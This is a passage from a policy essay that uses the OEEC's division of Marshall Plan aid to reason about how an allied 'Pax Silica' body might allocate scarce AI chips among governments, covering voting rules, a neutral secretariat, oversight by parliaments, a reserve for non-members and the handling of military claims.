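They also helped members that couldn't make a good case for themselves. When Greece failed to produce its figures, a group of British and French officials under Marjolin prepared the Greek estimate. Hall-Patch thought Greece may have got more aid this way than it would have with its own figures. A small ally without experts in AI infrastructure would need similar help, preferably from staff whose own governments weren't competing for the same chips.

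#### The German objection

The first division nearly failed over the Bizone, the part of Germany that American and British forces occupied. The OEEC proposed $364 million for it, less $90 million in exports that the Bizone would contribute to the rest of Europe. General Lucius Clay, the American military governor, thought this far too low, and his representative in Paris refused to ratify the draft. According to Time's *Corrective Lurch*, the other delegations called in Harriman, who persuaded Clay to put the interests of Europe as a whole first. The final figure was $414 million less $10 million, which raised the Bizone's net share from $274 million to $404 million.

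Some Europeans resented the American intervention. They had agreed to divide the aid themselves, yet an American general had blocked their draft and an American envoy had settled the dispute. The agreement still held, and Britain got $1,263 million, France $989 million and Italy $601 million.

A small country, which Brooks' notes don't name, was also unhappy with its share that year. Hall-Patch and Dag Hammarskjöld, the Swedish delegate who later led the United Nations, promised that the next division would treat it better. Their unwritten promise, which Britain later helped to keep, won the unanimous vote but committed part of the next year's aid in advance. Other members could reasonably have complained if they had learned of it only later. A chip body could make the same kind of promise, provided it published the terms.

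#### The British objection

The 1949–50 division was harder. The recipients' estimates came to about $5 billion, but they expected to receive about $3.7 billion. Britain was in a dollar crisis and had raised its estimate from $900 million to more than $1.5 billion. A working party proposed $840 million for Britain, less than it had wanted before the crisis. Time's *The Big Knife* reported that continental delegates accused Britain of losing interest in European solidarity, while the British said the others didn't understand their problems.

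Members then asked Snoy and Marjolin to reconsider the whole division. The two men finished the OEEC's *Report of the Chairman of the Council and the Secretary General* (1949) on 27 August. Papers Past's *Marshall Aid Allocation*, a newspaper report from two days later, put Britain's new share at about £240 million, up from £210 million in the previous plan. The new share came to $962 million, which was more than Britain's original estimate but less than two-thirds of its raised claim. Every delegation accepted the result. Fifteen years later, Hall-Patch remembered this second round as the easy one, in which a working group went to a country hotel and came back with an agreement, but the 1949 reports are more reliable on this point.

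The recommendation was unanimous, but the Americans, as the donor, made the final decision. They insisted on taking $150 million from the total for a common fund, which reduced Britain's share to about $920 million.

#### Fixed percentages

The members didn't repeat this exercise, partly because they were exhausted. They based the division of later aid on the 1949 percentages, which gave Britain about a quarter. In *Baron Jean-Charles Snoy Oral History Interview* (Wilson, 1970), Snoy said that for two years everything in the OEEC had revolved around Marshall aid and its division. In autumn 1949, ministers decided to simplify the yearly planning drastically because it left the organisation too little time for wider economic problems.

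Fixed percentages also removed a bad incentive. When shares followed each country's estimated dollar shortage, a government that reduced its shortage risked losing aid, and one that exaggerated it might gain. But the fixed percentages reflected Britain's 1949 crisis for years afterwards. Avoiding the same incentive with chips is another reason to negotiate percentages every two years instead of every quarter, as long as a country can return chips it doesn't have the electricity to run.

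#### What was different about the aid

The OEEC's procedure was backed by an American threat to withhold all aid, which Snoy called "the stick" that made governments cooperate. An allied chip body would have nothing similar unless the United States refused to discuss chips with any government separately. The Gulf states have shown that separate talks can work very well for a government with money to invest. Even in the Marshall Plan, American officials didn't always support the common procedure. Ernst van der Beugel, a Dutch official of the period, recalled in a Truman Library interview that American missions in individual countries sided with their host governments on how to divide the aid.

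The donor also wanted none of the dollars for itself. With chips, the United States would be both the main supplier and by far the largest claimant, so it couldn't easily mediate neutrally between Germany and Japan if American companies wanted the same chips.

Hall-Patch saw cooperation weaken when the donor and the largest recipient had needs of their own. After the Korean War began in 1950, Britain insisted in Washington that it had to have raw materials, and put the interests of other OEEC members second. He said the OEEC never regained its earlier spirit of cooperation. His account may be nostalgic, but it concerns the same shortages that led to the Materials Conference, and those shortages resemble the chip shortage more closely than the division of aid does.

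### Who has a claim to be heard

Supplier states can argue that they bear the cost of an allocation and the risk that chips end up with an adversary. Recipients can't expect these states to accept always being outvoted. But the power that comes from controlling a scarce input doesn't by itself give a state the right to decide who else may have the product. According to an analysis published by WITA, a Washington trade association, countries belong to Pax Silica because they control such inputs. On this account, South Korea was a founding signatory because its companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory.

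Taiwan fits this pattern badly because it makes most of the chips but had not signed. A body that recommended how to divide TSMC's output without including Taiwanese officials would fail the most basic test of participation, and TSMC might not cooperate with it. China would object to a seat for Taiwan, but Taiwan already belongs to the World Trade Organization as a separate customs territory, and the body could copy that form of membership.

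Allies can argue for a share of the compute on two grounds. Some have earned a share by giving something up, as Japan did when it restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China. Others have contributed little but would suffer if their hospitals, universities and armed forces depended entirely on foreign systems. An allocating body that considered only what allies had contributed would reproduce the bargaining it was supposed to replace.

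Companies own the chips and hold the contracts. In the earlier example, cloud companies had reserved 850,000 of a million H100-equivalents, and moving 80,000 of those to Germany would delay about 9% of their order. The cloud companies should get notice, a chance to explain the damage and perhaps compensation, but not a vote, because they would be voting on their own deliveries. Chipmakers and cloud companies know more than governments about which chips will arrive and when, so the staff would have to consult them constantly and keep a public record of the contacts.

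#### National parliaments

Parliaments have had little to do with Pax Silica so far. In early June 2026, the committee of EU governments' ambassadors authorised the European Commission to join. Verfassungsblog's *Binding Without Debating* (2026) points out that the European Parliament held no debate beforehand and that nobody published an impact assessment. Britain had joined in December 2025. Howell wrote in *Pax Silica* (2026), a hostile opinion piece on a Labour left website, that as far as he could tell Parliament hadn't debated that decision in advance either.

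Ministers can answer that the declaration has no legal force and that parliaments don't usually vote on such texts. That is a good answer for a statement of shared beliefs, but it would be a poor one for a body whose recommendations cost money. The cloud reservation in the earlier example could cost Germany hundreds of millions of dollars. If the Bundestag first heard of the plan when it had to approve the payment, it could only pay or let Germany's share of the compute go to waste.

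Parliaments cannot debate a new table of shares every quarter. Before the country joins, a parliament could approve a general mandate that sets the purposes for which the government may claim chips and the most it may spend. After that, a yearly report and a hearing with the national delegate would probably be enough. The US Congress would want more, because it writes the priority-order law and could remove the president's power to help allies. In 1952, it nearly let the American legal basis for the Materials Conference expire.

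### The argument over Pax Silica

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher at Cambridge, criticised Pax Silica in June 2026 for binding allies to American technology without assuring them access to it. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), published in the same weeks, supports him. It reported that the EU and several European governments had signed Pax Silica while the White House was restricting their access to frontier models, and concluded that allies would have to get used to being trusted partners only in some cases. The licensing rule that reached Singapore in November similarly restricted access to chips.

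Leicht is more favourable in *Forging a Pax Silica*. He regards joining as a reasonable signal with little downside, and thinks the initiative hints at how the Western alliance could last now that Washington no longer makes unconditional commitments. Allies would stay together because each controlled something the others needed. Asia Society's *ASEAN Hedges with Pax Silica* similarly sees little downside in signing for Singapore, which trades heavily with China and relies on the United States for security. It cites a survey in which 66.3% of Singaporeans, forced to choose between the two powers, chose China, up from 47.1% in 2025. A government with voters like these would find it hard to defend a body that seemed to be directed against China.

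The US government's case rests on security and market share. According to a transcript from the Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica*, opponents have turned AI supply chains into tools of coercion, and "dependency is being used as a leash." The same speech sets the goal of making American-led systems the global default. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) gives more modest reasons: safer supply chains, better coordination with trusted partners and new business for European companies.

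Leicht is probably right that signing commits a government to little, since it can still buy what it likes. Ó hÉigeartaigh's worry applies afterwards, because a country that fills its data centres with American chips and trains its engineers on American software can't quickly change supplier, whatever it signed. The American speech makes this worry more reasonable, because relying on a global default is also a form of dependency.

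How the leading member applies the rules to itself may matter even more. The United States decided to allow sales of H200 chips to China for a 25% fee while asking partners to coordinate their export controls. *Pax Silica*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, quotes Pablo Chavez of CNAS, who called this "Discipline for the coalition, carve-outs for Washington." In Schmidt's terms this is a failure of procedure, and allies could resent it even if the sales did them no harm.

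Chavez (2026), in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, suggests a partial remedy. He accepts that Washington can't promise never to cut allies off from American AI, but thinks it can set clear rules for doing so and eventually put them into law. Such rules would let Germany distinguish a security measure from commercial pressure and give it specific grounds for complaint if Washington broke them, though they wouldn't guarantee it any chips.

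### States outside the club

Chips recommended for members come from the same factories as everyone else's, so an allied body would affect states that had no say in it. The poorest would suffer most from higher prices, and they have the least to offer in exchange. Such a body could also deepen the rivalry with China by giving both sides a reason to build separate blocs. *Pax Silica*, from the Nepalese research institute NIICE, already contrasts the American partnership with WAICO, a Chinese-led AI organisation that promises development projects in the global South. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes a hierarchy within the American-led system, in which allies help build the technology and become interdependent, while clients may buy chips and services on transactional terms.

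One complaint against an allied body is that governments would be organising the exclusion of non-members, which gives them a responsibility that a private seller doesn't have. Supporters can reply that non-members already lose out to cloud companies with more money, and that a committee could hardly treat them worse. This is true of prices, but it doesn't answer the complaint about responsibility.

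A reserve for non-members would help directly. If the body kept 5% of a quarterly supply of a million H100-equivalents, it could offer 50,000, or 1,000 each to 50 countries. No country could train a frontier model on 1,000 chips, but a university or health ministry could run existing models and adapt them to local languages. The body could also lend all 50,000 as one regional cluster, which would provide about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, roughly half the large training run in the earlier example. The Materials Conference set a small precedent when it recommended copper and zinc for Israel, which had no seat. Members would be tempted to take from the reserve when supply is short, so they should agree in advance that it shrinks only in proportion to the total.

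Observer rights would be easier to grant but would achieve less. Observers could read the forecasts, attend general discussions and argue for a share, but a country that watched others divide the chips and left with nothing might be angrier than before. Observer rights make most sense alongside a reserve, because observers would then have something to discuss.

Open membership criteria are harder for a supplier to accept because they limit its freedom to reward friendly governments. CEPA's article says Pax Silica needs a clear definition of who qualifies and why. A chip body could require every applicant to report honestly, protect against diversion, and have a site with power. It should also tell rejected applicants which condition they failed and let them apply again.

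The founders of the Marshall Plan dealt with a similar problem by inviting the Soviet Union. Hall-Patch recalled that its foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, wanted each country to name what it needed and receive American money without controls. Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary, replied that no state would issue a blank cheque. Snoy expected the Soviets to refuse but thought the invitation was right, because nobody could then say Western Europe had excluded them. An offer to China would be less convincing, because a main purpose of American controls is to keep the best chips from China. The body could still invite China to exchange information about accidents or plan jointly for poorer countries. It shouldn't describe its criteria as open to all if China could never meet them.

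The United Nations would do best on participation because its membership is nearly universal, but there are objections to giving it the whole task. Snoy and Hall-Patch both opposed using it for Marshall aid, Snoy because he expected a larger organisation to be too cumbersome and Hall-Patch because he thought the UN lacked the staff and structure. Today the obvious problem is that the United States, as the main supplier, wouldn't let China help decide where American chips go. A UN agency could reasonably manage the non-member reserve, because a poor country has more reason to trust an organisation in which it has a vote. The allied body would then decide only the reserve's size and security conditions.

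### Voting, staff and military secrets

Suppose the body has three supplier states and seven recipients. The choice of voting rule decides who can stop a recommendation:

| Rule | Votes needed | Who can block | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | All ten | Any member | One government can demand a private concession |
| Simple majority | Six of ten | Any five | Recipients can outvote all the suppliers |
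| Votes weighted by control of supply | Over half the weighted votes | Perhaps the United States alone | Recipients have little influence |
| Double majority | Two suppliers and four recipients | Two suppliers or four recipients | The majority may outvote the supplier whose chips it needs |

Unanimity worked in the OEEC, although Hall-Patch remembered Greece and Turkey holding up decisions at length. Members eventually gave way because the alternative was no aid. Without that pressure, a single government could prevent a body allocating compute from making any recommendation.

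A supplier can keep its chips without a veto, since it can ignore the advice. A veto would let it block a recommendation that it would otherwise have to reject in public. A double majority therefore seems best. The body could issue the recommendation with any dissent attached, much as the Materials Conference allowed for majority reports, and the supplier would have to explain any refusal. This might make Washington less willing to join. If so, the members could begin with a rule that lets a supplier delay a recommendation for two weeks but not block it.

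Ten delegations can't draft a table of shares together. The OEEC relied on a small elected executive committee, which had seven members in 1950. In April of that year, the OEEC abolished a consultative group of eleven that *Organization For European Economic Cooperation* describes as unwieldy. The staff should write the first draft by applying the formula the members have already chosen.

#### A neutral secretariat

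Accounts of the OEEC give individuals a lot of credit. Time's *The Brain* attributed the first agreement largely to Marjolin's energy, patience and charm. Hall-Patch said the work would have failed without Marjolin, Snoy and Hammarskjöld, and remembered Marjolin fighting the French delegate, Hervé Alphand, who was defending French interests. Marjolin was French himself, and his willingness to oppose France probably did more for the secretariat's reputation than any rule about independence.

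Few of these people were formally neutral. Belgium received almost no direct aid, which made Snoy a good choice to divide it. But his report with Marjolin also covered the credits that other countries used to buy Belgian goods, so his government had a large interest in part of the result. Hall-Patch chaired the executive committee while still receiving British Cabinet papers, so he knew what London would support, and other delegations had to trust him not to misuse that knowledge. The Belgians had already refused a Briton as chairman of the council.

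A body that allocates chips shouldn't count on finding another Marjolin. It could choose a chair from a member that wasn't claiming chips that year and pay its staff from a budget fixed for several years, so that no government could cut their salaries after an unwelcome draft recommendation. Staff shouldn't be on leave from a chipmaker or a national licensing office. They should publish their calculations and correct mistakes openly, because outsiders can't judge their character.

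#### What the body can keep secret

Publishing everything would expose military plans. A government that reports 60,000 chips for a defence cluster tells its adversaries roughly how large a model it can train, and perhaps where to look for the building. The Materials Conference avoided the problem by accepting military claims unchecked and deducting them from the supply before dividing the rest.

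That method would strongly favor large military powers. In the earlier example, three governments claimed a million chips from a supply of 600,000, and A's proportional share was 300,000. If A labels 200,000 of the 500,000 chips it claims as military and the body deducts them first, the remaining 400,000 chips cover half the remaining claims. A then receives 350,000 chips, a gain of 50,000 from relabeling alone, while B receives 150,000 and C 100,000. If the body capped the military deduction at 50,000 chips per member, A would gain only about 10,500, assuming B and C made no military claims.

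In addition to a cap, two or three auditors with security clearances could check samples of the military claims and tell the other members only whether the totals were reasonable. Clearing the auditors could take a long time, since even the United States and Australia don't recognise each other's clearances. Meanwhile, the body could publish each country's civilian deliveries every quarter and one combined military figure for all members a year later. A government that refused to show the auditors a sample could draw its military chips from its civilian share.
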